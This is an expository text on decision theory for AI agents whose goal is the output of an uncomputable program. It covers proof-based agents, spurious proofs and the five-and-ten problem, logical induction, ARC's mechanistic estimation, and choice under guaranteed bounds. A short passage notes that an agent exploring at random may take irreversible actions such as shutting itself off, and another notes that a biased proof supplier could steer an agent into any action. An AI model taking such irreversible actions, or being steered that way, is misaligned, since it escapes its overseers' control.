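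Since the agent performs only one action, its theorems about the other actions have false premises. In standard logic, a statement "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes only box 2, the statement "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $7".

Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent could prove both that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and that it yields $7. Together, the two theorems imply that it won't take both boxes. From this it could prove that taking both boxes yields any sum, such as a billion dollars, and it would then take both boxes, contradicting what it had proved. A sound proof system proves only truths, so this can't happen. Each action therefore has only one provable value, provided that the search is long enough to include the few extra steps of this argument. When the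 agent acts on a theorem, it makes the theorem's premise true, so it gets the output it expected.

### Preference as a definition

Nesov then argued that the goal needn't be a program. The agent needs axioms that define a constant U, the utility, and axioms that define its own action. It can then look for theorems that connect the two. A program is one way to define U, but any definition in a suitable logical language will do, even one that specifies a number by its properties without describing how to calculate it. Nesov called the definition of U the agent's preference.

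The strongest reply to the worry that nobody will ever run the goal program is that the agent doesn't need a run to get its facts. On Nesov's account, it proves things about U, as mathematicians did about the number of primes below 10^100.

A commenter objected that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove more about one program than about another, even if both compute the same number. Nesov agreed, and replied that what matters is how the constant is defined, "and not at all what that constant is". An agent whose goal was simply the number 1,000,000 would have nothing to do, whereas one whose goal is the output of world() can find out how that output depends on its choice.

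### Why the agent must not learn the answer too early

An agent of this kind can choose only while it doesn't know the actual output. Suppose that before deciding, it proves that world() = 1,000. If it also proves that taking only box 2 yields a million, it can deduce that it won't take only box 2. It can then prove that taking only box 2 yields a billion, so it takes only box 2, and the proof system has proved a falsehood. If the system is sound, the agent therefore never proves both of the first two statements before deciding. If it learns the output first, the only value it can find for any action is the output it already knows, so it has nothing to compare.

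The same applies to the agent's knowledge of its own decision. A proof of that decision always exists, because agent() is a program that halts, and a complete record of its run proves what it returns. Nesov (2012) concluded in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the best one can hope for is that the agent doesn't find such a proof before it acts.

Learning someone else's decision too early can also leave an agent worse off. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a game of Slepnev's in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The person knows only that the agent is very good at predicting people, and so writes 9. The agent proves that the person will write 9, so the best it can do is write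 1.

### When no proof arrives in time

The loops for actions A, B and C show how restrictive it is to require an exact value. The scoring program takes an action as input, but score(agent()) takes no input, so it can serve as world(). A short proof shows that A scores 50. For B and C, unless somebody finds a shortcut, a proof of the exact score is about as long as the run. The agent finds only the theorem about A's score and takes A, even though a few lines of interval analysis prove that B scores at least 60.

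The agent would choose B if it also accepted theorems of the form "if I do this, the output is at least u", as in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012). It would still need a rule for when it can't prove anything useful. Slepnev suggested a random action, or zero. Soares and Fallenstein's version takes the first action on its list. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) requires a proof for every action, and if one is missing the agent must "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A commenter proposed assigning a value of zero to actions without a proof. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting choice optimal.

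With a goal program like Christiano's, this fallback could determine everything the agent does. If the agent waits until it can prove exactly what number the simulated person would return, it will do whatever its designers chose as the default, and the goal will have no effect. Designers who want the goal to affect the agent's actions have to let it act on weaker evidence, such as bounds or probabilities.

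### The five-and-ten problem

The agent has no guidance when it lacks a proof, and even a valid proof can mislead it. Suppose that an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and that world() returns the amount it takes. The agent should take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise.

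This agent takes the $5 because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, if a proof system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, world() returns 5, and if the agent takes the $10, world() returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent searches for long enough to find it, and takes the $5.
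2. world() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can reproduce it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. Every step of the proof is valid and its conclusion is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would have happened.

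Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by building an agent that looks only for reasons to take the $5. An agent that looks for any proof about the two bills, shortest first, quickly finds that the $5 bill brings 5 and the $10 bill brings 10. But this works only because world() is simple. If world() runs a long calculation before returning the 10, the natural proof has to include the steps of that calculation, which makes it long. The spurious proof doesn't need those steps, so the agent may find it first.

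*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012, posting as cousin_it) describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and acts only on those it has checked and found valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10, but the supplier looks only for a proof that action 1 is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one. The agent verifies the proof, so it takes action 1 and gets 5. Nesov commented that the supplier differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in ignoring natural proofs, and that a machine with this bias could use its proofs to make an agent do anything.

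The 2010 algorithm has some protection against spurious proofs because it examines every proof up to its limit and takes the action with the highest proven value. If it could prove early in its search that it wouldn't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 would bring a billion, and it would take the $10. This requires a suitable limit, and in 2011 Slepnev complained that the limit was a magic constant that nobody could derive from world() alone. Without a limit, the agent has to stop at some point, perhaps when it has one value for each action, and by then it may have found a spurious proof and missed the natural one.

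This problem is worst when nobody can run the goal program, because the natural proof of B's exact score may take 10^30 steps, while a spurious proof needs only some facts about the agent's own code.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Nesov's 2011 remedy is a rule that the agent applies before anything else. If it can prove that it won't perform some action, it immediately performs that action. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. For example, an agent that proved it wouldn't jump off a bridge would have to jump, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system doesn't prove falsehoods, so if the agent's system is sound, no such proof exists and the rule never forces it to act.

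In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev used the rule to prove that the agent solves Newcomb's problem. He gave the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. The code of world() implies that taking only box 2 yields 1,000,000. If the system also proved that this action yields 42, it would follow that the agent doesn't take only box 2. The rule would then make the agent take only box 2, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore proves no value except 1,000,000 for this action, and by the same argument none except 1,000 for taking both boxes.

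No real machine has such an oracle, so Nesov's version for ordinary computers applies the rule only to proofs up to a certain length. If the natural proofs have length L, combining one with a spurious proof of the same length would prove, in little more than 2L steps, that the agent won't perform the action. Applying the rule to all proofs up to that length is therefore enough to rule out such spurious proofs. But the designer has to know L in advance, and nobody knows it for a goal program of 10^30 passes. A commenter added that a longer check changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the natural proofs, and Nesov agreed that this was possible.

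Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, called the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Yet his main result suggests the rule is hard to avoid. He studied agents with an oracle that check the possible outputs for each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best choice starts with the highest possible output for every action. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because an agent that could prove it wouldn't perform an action could also prove that the action yields the highest output, and would choose accordingly.

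The rule protects an agent only when it reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" in a world that gives 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. One can easily prove that this program never returns Medium, and therefore that if it returned Medium, the world would give 3. So an agent working out the program's best option may pick Medium. The rule doesn't help here because the program, unlike Nesov's agent, won't respond to the proof by returning Medium.

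Garrabrant raised another difficulty in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). The rule assumes that an agent that can prove a statement can also prove its obvious consequences. An agent without this ability might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" but fail to prove "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't be triggered, and the spurious argument could still succeed.

### Avoiding the comparison

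In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) traced the failure to the comparison between actions. An agent that only wants an output of at least 7 can look for a proof that the output will be at least 7 if it takes some action, and then take that action. This makes the theorem's premise true, so the output is at least 7. With a target of 55, such an agent would choose B based on the interval analysis. But it has no reason to look for anything better than its target, and if the target is too high, it finds no proof to act on.

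One compromise is to give the agent a fallback action and let it switch whenever it proves that another action is better, but Fallenstein showed that this brings the problem back. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent may prove that taking the $10 would give a payoff of only 1 and taking the $5 would give 5. It then takes the $5, and the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

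Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* gives a counterexample in which an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning at the time, and this expectation is why it goes left. It would get better evidence by occasionally trying every action at random, but Garrabrant pointed out that an agent that does this will sometimes try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

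### The objection from practical program analysis

Some computer scientists doubt that this matters in practice. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers routinely prove useful properties of programs, as they did for the Airbus code with Astrée. People also predict their own behaviour fairly well without formal logic. If a machine has to reason about its own decisions, its designers can structure it to make that reasoning easy.

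This is a good answer to the objection that Rice's theorem makes proof-based choice hopeless. But engineers succeed partly by writing programs that are easy to analyse, and someone who wants the goal program to include a faithful model of a human brain can't simplify it as freely.

The five-and-ten problem has a different source. Both programs halt and the agent finds a proof of the statement P, but the agent's conclusions determine the behaviour they are about. Ordinary program analysis has no such loop. Astrée's conclusions about flight software, for example, don't affect what the software does. Designers can break the loop by making the agent treat its own action as a free input, as most engineers would. The agent then handles the two bills correctly, but in Newcomb's problem it no longer accounts for the fact that the separate predictor's output has to match its own.

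People seem to manage with something in between. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Demski suggested that somebody who knows they will take the $10 can still imagine taking the $5 by thinking only about the external consequences. If they also think about themselves, they may reach absurd conclusions, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. These conclusions don't harm a person who takes the $10 anyway, but a formal agent could reach equally absurd conclusions about taking the $10 and so take the $5.

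Long proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. This lets an agent find more of the natural proofs, but it doesn't remove the spurious ones, because they are valid and pass the same check.

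## Acting on the expected output

An agent that waits for proofs of exact scores takes action A, which scores 50, and ignores what it could reasonably guess about B and C. Many economists or statisticians would instead treat the goal program's output as an uncertain quantity, like next year's price of wheat. For each action, the agent assigns a probability to each number the program might return, multiplies each number by its probability, and adds the results to get the expected value. It then takes the action with the highest expected value.

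Suppose the agent expects a score of 75 from B. For C, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a score of 95 and 0.2 to a score of 20, so it expects 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80. It therefore chooses C, although static analysis guarantees a score of at least 60 from B and only 0 from C.

This choice depends heavily on the estimate of 0.8. C has the higher expected score only if the probability of 95 is above 11/15, or about 0.73. An agent that estimated 0.7 would choose B, so anyone who defends C has to explain why 0.8 is a better estimate than 0.7.

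Averaging the possible outputs is easier to defend than the probabilities assigned to them. Economists define utility so that an option with these two chances is exactly as good as getting 80 for certain. Christiano's construction treats the modelled person's number as a utility, and that person can choose the number knowing how the AI will use it.

### Logical omniscience

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example to show how real people differ from the agents of standard decision theory: someone is offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Few people could do it, although the answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts of arithmetic that everybody accepts. As with the parity contract, the rules of probability require anyone who is sure of those facts to be sure of the answer too. Philosophers call this assumption logical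 omniscience.

It comes from the rule that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a coherent reasoner has to be equally sure of both. The same goes for C's exact score, so splitting the probability between 95 and 20 breaks the rule, whatever the score is.

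Letting the agent be slightly unsure of its premises doesn't help much. If a conclusion follows from two premises that are each more than 99 per cent probable, it must be more than 98 per cent probable, because it can be false only if at least one premise is. This bound depends on the number of premises, not the number of steps to the conclusion. A goal program a few lines long could take 10^30 passes to reach its result, so an agent that is nearly certain of the code must be nearly certain of a result that far away.

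Schwarz also gives the example of chess. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either one player has a strategy that always wins or both can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. They don't need to calculate, because they are already certain of everything their evidence implies. So the standard theory, on which an agent should maximise expected value, describes an agent that would already know the output of its goal program.

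In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a remedy, which is to apply the rule only after the agent has proved the implication. This permits the 0.8 and the 0.2, but it also permits nearly everything else. An agent could be 95 per cent sure that C scores above 90 and also 95 per cent sure that C scores below 30, as long as the agent hadn't yet noticed the conflict. The remedy doesn't explain which probabilities are reasonable before the agent has a proof.

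### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues found such an account by weakening an argument for the rules of probability. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. When the bets are about logical facts, finding such a set can take as much work as working out the facts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that bettors with limited computing power cannot win unlimited money from the agent.

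Logical induction models the agent as running a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the agent sets a price for every share, and a price of 80 cents for "C scores 95" means a probability of 0.8. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, and traders buy and sell at the agent's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, given the theorems published so far, never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible winnings grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its market using a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps needed on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

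Suppose the agent keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell it one share, wait until somebody computes the digit, then sell it a share in a later digit. About one share in ten costs the trader a dollar, so the trader gains an average of 10 cents per share and can continue forever. The agent can avoid this only if its price approaches 10 cents. A shorter paper by the same group, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), argues more generally that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market.

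A computer can calculate such prices. The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so for any one trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm merges the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

A logical inductor's prices therefore obey all the rules of probability in the limit. If a program's outputs always fall within some range, the prices come to reflect this without each run having to finish, so the inductor can learn from experience some of what an interval analysis proves. It also learns to trust its later prices more than its present ones, as an agent should if it expects to keep thinking.

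However, these guarantees hold only in the limit or after a time that may be extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and note that it doesn't make decisions or use its resources efficiently. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An agent that has to choose between B and C by a certain day could therefore give "C scores 95" any price on that day and still satisfy the criterion.

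The traders in the π example also depend on somebody eventually computing the digits, but nobody will ever compute C's score. The agent can at best learn from programs that do finish, such as the same loop with a thousand or a million passes, and hope that the pattern continues.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians can often estimate a number without a proof or a long record of similar cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to describe this skill precisely in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Christiano, who wrote the 2012 specification, was by then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The basic principle is that if an estimator knows the average of X and the average of Y but nothing about how they are related, it should estimate the average of XY as the product of those two averages. It keeps this estimate until someone points out a connection.

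Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. But they are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Adjusting for this and for similar effects from 3, 5 and the larger primes raises the estimate by about 30 per cent, which gives about 2.5×10^95 pairs below 10^100.

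A correction can also overturn an estimate. The same first step predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that somebody will notice such a connection.

Another of their examples is very close to a goal program. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Imagine a program that applies it to each of the 2^256 possible strings of 256 bits, then returns 1 if any result consists entirely of zeros and 0 otherwise. Nobody could ever run it. If every result behaves like an independent random string, each has a chance of 2^−256 of being all zeros, and the chance that at least one is comes to

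1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

An agent that had to bet on this program's output could start from 63 per cent.

#### A small circuit

The circuit below shows how an estimate changes as the estimator accounts for more connections. It reproduces the numbers from an example by Christiano and colleagues. Its three input bits, z1, z2 and z3, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and XOR means "exactly one of the two is 1".

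```
s = z1 XOR z3
g = (z1 OR z2) AND s
h = (z2 OR z3) AND s
output = g XOR h
```

The simplest method treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. Each OR is 1 with probability 3/4 and s is 1 with probability 1/2, so g and h are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 if exactly one of them is, which gives an estimate of

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47.

This is too high, because g and h share the bit s. When s is 0, both are 0 and so is the output. When s is 1, g and h equal the two ORs. If the estimator still treats the ORs as independent, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 2 × (3/4)(1/4) = 3/8. Since s is 1 only half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is too low.

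Another connection is that z1 and z3 are opposites when s is 1. Then, if z2 is 1, both ORs are 1 and the output is 0. If z2 is 0, exactly one OR is 1, so the output is 1. The true probability is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Checking all eight inputs confirms this, since only (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give an output of 1.

This circuit is small enough to check, but for a large one nobody can tell whether the estimator has found all the connections that matter. Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose that three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and the estimator puts their sum at 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone could deliberately skew the estimate by choosing which valid arguments to present.

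#### Conditions for a good estimator

Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimates. Its estimates should also be consistent with proofs, so given the interval analysis of B, it should never estimate B's score at less than 60. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all the listed properties. Their best attempt sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

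They also describe an estimator that respects proofs but is still very bad. It takes the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator puts XY at 1/2, although 1/4 would be sensible. It also gives 1/2 to X(1 − Y), (1 − X)Y and (1 − X)(1 − Y), so its estimates add up to 2 for four quantities that always total 1. For the three actions, the midpoints would be 50 for A, 80 for B and 50 for C. The agent would choose B only because its interval is narrower and higher.

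*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the agent estimates C's score at 80 but expects that another hour of thought would on average bring the estimate to 85, its estimate should already be 85.

#### Where the numbers for B and C could come from

The test in C's loop might simulate a day in a person's life, adding 1 to the score if the person approves and subtracting 1 if they disapprove. The agent can't simulate 10^30 days, but it can assume they are independent. If there are six approvals for every five disapprovals, then in the long run each score is 5/6 as likely as the score one point above it. The average distance below 100 is (5/6)/(1 − 5/6) = 5, so the agent expects a score of 95. If there are instead 22 disapprovals for every 21 approvals, the same kind of calculation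 gives an expected score of about 20. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 could describe the agent's uncertainty about whether the person approves or disapproves more often. The expected score is still 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 = 80.

Presuming independence gives a more extreme result for B, whose score can only rise. If even one day in a billion billion adds a point, the score reaches 100 long before the end. The agent could still expect 75 if it seriously doubted that the person would ever approve. For example, it might assign a probability of 5/8 to no day adding a point and 3/8 to at least 40 days adding one, which gives an expected score of 5/8 × 60 + 3/8 × 100 = 75.

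These estimates depend on the assumption that one day has no lasting effect on the next. If the simulated person learns from experience or becomes bitter, the estimate for C could change as much as the one for the circuit did.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on a random sample of inputs. Sampling is impossible if nobody can run the program, and it works badly for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate the probability of an alarm. Someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply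 the three estimates.

ARC uses "mechanistic" for estimates based on a program's structure. Suppose a simple argument gives 0 as a program's average output, but the program returns 1 on all 100 inputs checked, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because there is no known structural reason for the other inputs to give the same result as those 100. The mechanistic estimate would change only with an explanation of why the program returns 1.

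ARC conjectures that, given enough information about how a program got its settings, mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. This implies, for example, that someone who knew the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of two chess-playing networks could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play a game.

The clearest evidence so far is about a simple kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, where n is the network's width, then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes networks with random weights and estimates their average output over random inputs from the weights alone. The Alignment Research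 Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as done "without running the model even once".

The method passes a description of all the inputs through the network, layer by layer. The description consists of cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the values, the second-order ones measure how the values vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. Except in simple cases, it has to approximate the effect of the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. If a value follows a standard bell curve around 0, for example, its average after this step is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be found without sampling.

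This resembles the interval analysis of B and C, which also passes a simplified description through a program one step at a time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls such methods deduction–projection estimators, because they alternate between performing a step exactly and simplifying the result. Unlike an interval analysis, these estimators aren't sound. They give no guaranteed range, and their simplifications can make the answer too high or too low.

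Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best method is about n times faster than sampling, where n is the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At a width of 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new methods often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

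The results for rare events were even better. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. That many samples are nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but their method's typical error stayed under 30 per cent even for events 100 times rarer than that. This could help an agent whose goal program very occasionally returns a disastrous score.

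A goal program usually outputs a single number, not an average over inputs. Christiano and colleagues regard estimating the two as nearly the same problem, since an estimator can treat an input it can't compute as random. The larger difficulties are depth and structure. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of layers to width, raised to a power that grows with the detail of the description. A loop with 10^30 passes is like a network with 10^30 layers, so the conjecture gives no useful limit on the error. But depth isn't always a problem. The estimate for C was easy because the starting score no longer matters after so many passes.

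To improve the methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the company AIcrowd set up a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the first phase had 32 layers and a width of 256. In the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, they had 16 layers and a width of 1,024.

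The more serious difficulty with a program that contains a person is the program's structure. The method works because random weights produce values that roughly follow a bell curve. Training creates specific connections that the method would miss, and ARC expects that an estimator would need some form of advice about which ones to track. A human brain is also shaped by a great deal of learning, and the modelled person's opinions depend on the kind of connections that a random network lacks.

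### Maximising whatever is valuable

Moral philosophers have a similar problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct can't look up the answer, and more observation may not settle it. One proposal is to weight each theory's evaluation of an action by the probability that the theory is true. But this requires a common scale, which the theories don't provide.

The scores for B and C show why the scale matters. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.8 and gives C a score of 95 and B a score of 75. A rival theory has a probability of 0.2 and gives C a score of 20 and B a score of 75. The first theory contributes 0.8 × 20 = 16 in favour of C and the rival contributes 0.2 × 55 = 11 in favour of B, so C wins. If one unit on the rival theory is worth two on the first, the 11 becomes 22 and B wins, but neither theory determines the exchange rate between their units.

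In "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed that the agent should assign probabilities to hypotheses about how valuable each option is, without relying on theories, and maximise expected value under the description "whatever is valuable". An agent with a goal program does much the same when it maximises "whatever this program would return".

Ron Aboodi's reply, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, argues that Carr's method doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons of value. An agent that gives a probability to "C is worth 95" still needs a reason for 95 instead of 190, whether or not it mentions a theory. Aboodi still thinks there is a way to put the method into practice.

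A goal program provides a common scale because every score would come from the same program. The ethical problem of how to trade off moral considerations against each other remains, but in Christiano's construction the modelled person has to solve it, and the AI only has to estimate that person's answer.

### What counts as a valid prediction

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, saw a problem with using an AI to predict the result of very long human deliberation. Exact predictions may be infeasible, and she thought it hard to specify what would make an approximate prediction valid without already having specified the goal in some other way. A weather forecaster can check many forecasts of 0.8 against the weather that followed, but an agent that gives C a 0.8 probability of scoring 95 can't check its estimate this way, because it will never learn C's score.

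Christiano replied that the AI should choose the action with the highest expected score, given its uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the output. He thought this was the right meaning of "approximate prediction". Such an AI avoids the mistake of the agent that kept maximising its 1962 guess at the number of primes. But his reply doesn't explain why the AI should say 0.8 and not 0.7.

Kosoy argued that good predictors exist mainly for problems that come with a supply of solved examples. People's intuitions about mathematics, for instance, come from statements with short proofs or refutations, and she expected them to do very poorly on other statements. A long process of reflection offers no solved examples, because nobody has ever completed one of the required length. Christiano accepted that no predictor was likely to be provably optimal in such cases, but pointed out that a person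 can sincerely do their best to maximise the result of an elaborate process of reflection. He thought this would be enough, as long as the AI was excellent at practical tasks such as gathering resources, where it does get feedback.

Kosoy had further doubts about programs that might never halt. She expected that nobody would ever find a computable quantity that deserved to be called the probability that a program halts. In the discussion of her post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a commenter asked how an AI without such a probability could decide whether to invest in a search that might never succeed. Kosoy answered that with a suitable goal the AI needs to know only whether the search would succeed within some fixed time, because a later success wouldn't be worth the resources spent. Logical inductors do put a computable price on "this program halts" every day, but any given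 day's price may be badly wrong. The loops for A, B and C avoid this problem because they certainly halt, but a goal program that lets a person reflect for as long as they like might not.

Christiano also proposed handing some of the difficult questions to the reflection itself. As Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* explains, an AI that maximises the expected goodness of the world needs rules for what it means to suppose that it takes a given action, and probabilities for different possible worlds. Christiano didn't want to fix these rules in advance. He suggested replacing the question "how good is this world?" with

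U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U′. The person who reflects can work out the correct decision theory and use it to judge the action. Because U′ takes an action as its input, the AI can estimate a score for each action without reasoning about which one it will take. It therefore avoids the comparison that led the proof-searching agent to take the $5.

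The person in the reflection now has to understand what each action would lead to. Christiano didn't think this was a serious problem, because a consequence that neither the AI nor the person can foresee can't affect the AI's choice under either definition. The reflection therefore only has to be as wise as the AI. Christiano was less sure whether a very capable AI would be organised around maximising a single quantity, and he considered this the best remaining reason to study decision theory.

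Delegation can't supply the probabilities that the AI needs to act. The reflection might reach an excellent theory of how to reason about unknown outputs, but its conclusions are part of an output that nobody will compute. Before the AI can use them, it has to estimate what they would be, using whatever methods its designers gave it. Christiano acknowledged that "a sleight of hand" in the definition can't remove this algorithmic problem. He hoped only that the definition would spare people from committing too early to one philosophical answer, and that an AI uncertain about the result would behave sensibly in the meantime.

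## Acting only on guaranteed bounds

An agent that maximises expected value picks C because it assigns a probability of 0.8 to C scoring 95, an estimate nobody will ever be able to check. A more cautious agent would use only the bounds that a sound analysis guarantees: A scores exactly 50, B scores between 60 and 100, and C scores between 0 and 100. It doesn't need to estimate which scores within an interval are likely. However, the guaranteed bounds may be too weak to settle a choice, or may rule out an action that would have turned out well.

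### Possible outputs and acceptable outcomes

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if the score is certain to be acceptable, and that any score of at least 55 is acceptable. Write P for the set of outputs that the program could really give and G for the set of acceptable scores. The action is safe if P lies within G. The agent can't compute P, so it uses an over-approximation P#, and checks whether that lies within G:

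P ⊆ P# ⊆ G.

B passes, because every number from 60 to 100 is at least 55. C fails, because [0, 100] includes scores below 55. If C would score 95, the agent has turned down a good action. But making P# larger can never cause the agent to accept a bad action, since an action passes only if every member of P# is acceptable.

Making G larger has the opposite effect. If the designers describe the acceptable scores too broadly, as "at least 45", A passes with a score of 50. This mistake is easy to make when G is hard to define. Designers who want an agent to avoid harm, but can't say exactly what harm is, should choose a definition of harm that also covers some harmless outcomes. That makes G smaller, which is the safer error.

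An over-approximation also can't show that a good result is possible. The interval for C contains 90, but it would contain 90 even if C scored 3. To show that a program can give an output, one needs an under-approximation, such as a record of a run that gave it. C has only one output, so the only useful under-approximation is the exact score, which may take 10^30 passes to find. Similarly, an agent that plans to undo an action if it goes wrong needs to know that recovery is possible, and an analysis that fails to rule out recovery doesn't show this.

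### Choosing between intervals

B is certain to beat A, because B scores at least 60 and A scores 50. The bounds don't determine how C ranks, since it could be the best of the three actions or the worst.

Under the cautious rule, the agent takes the action with the highest guaranteed minimum. The minimums are 50 for A, 60 for B and 0 for C, so it takes B.

Another rule is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an action is the difference between its score and the score of the best action available. The agent works out the largest regret each action could have, and takes the action whose largest regret is smallest.

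| Action | Guaranteed minimum | Worst case for regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | B or C scores 100 | 50 |
| B | 60 | B scores 60 and C scores 100 | 40 |
| C | 0 | C scores 0 and B scores 100 | 100 |

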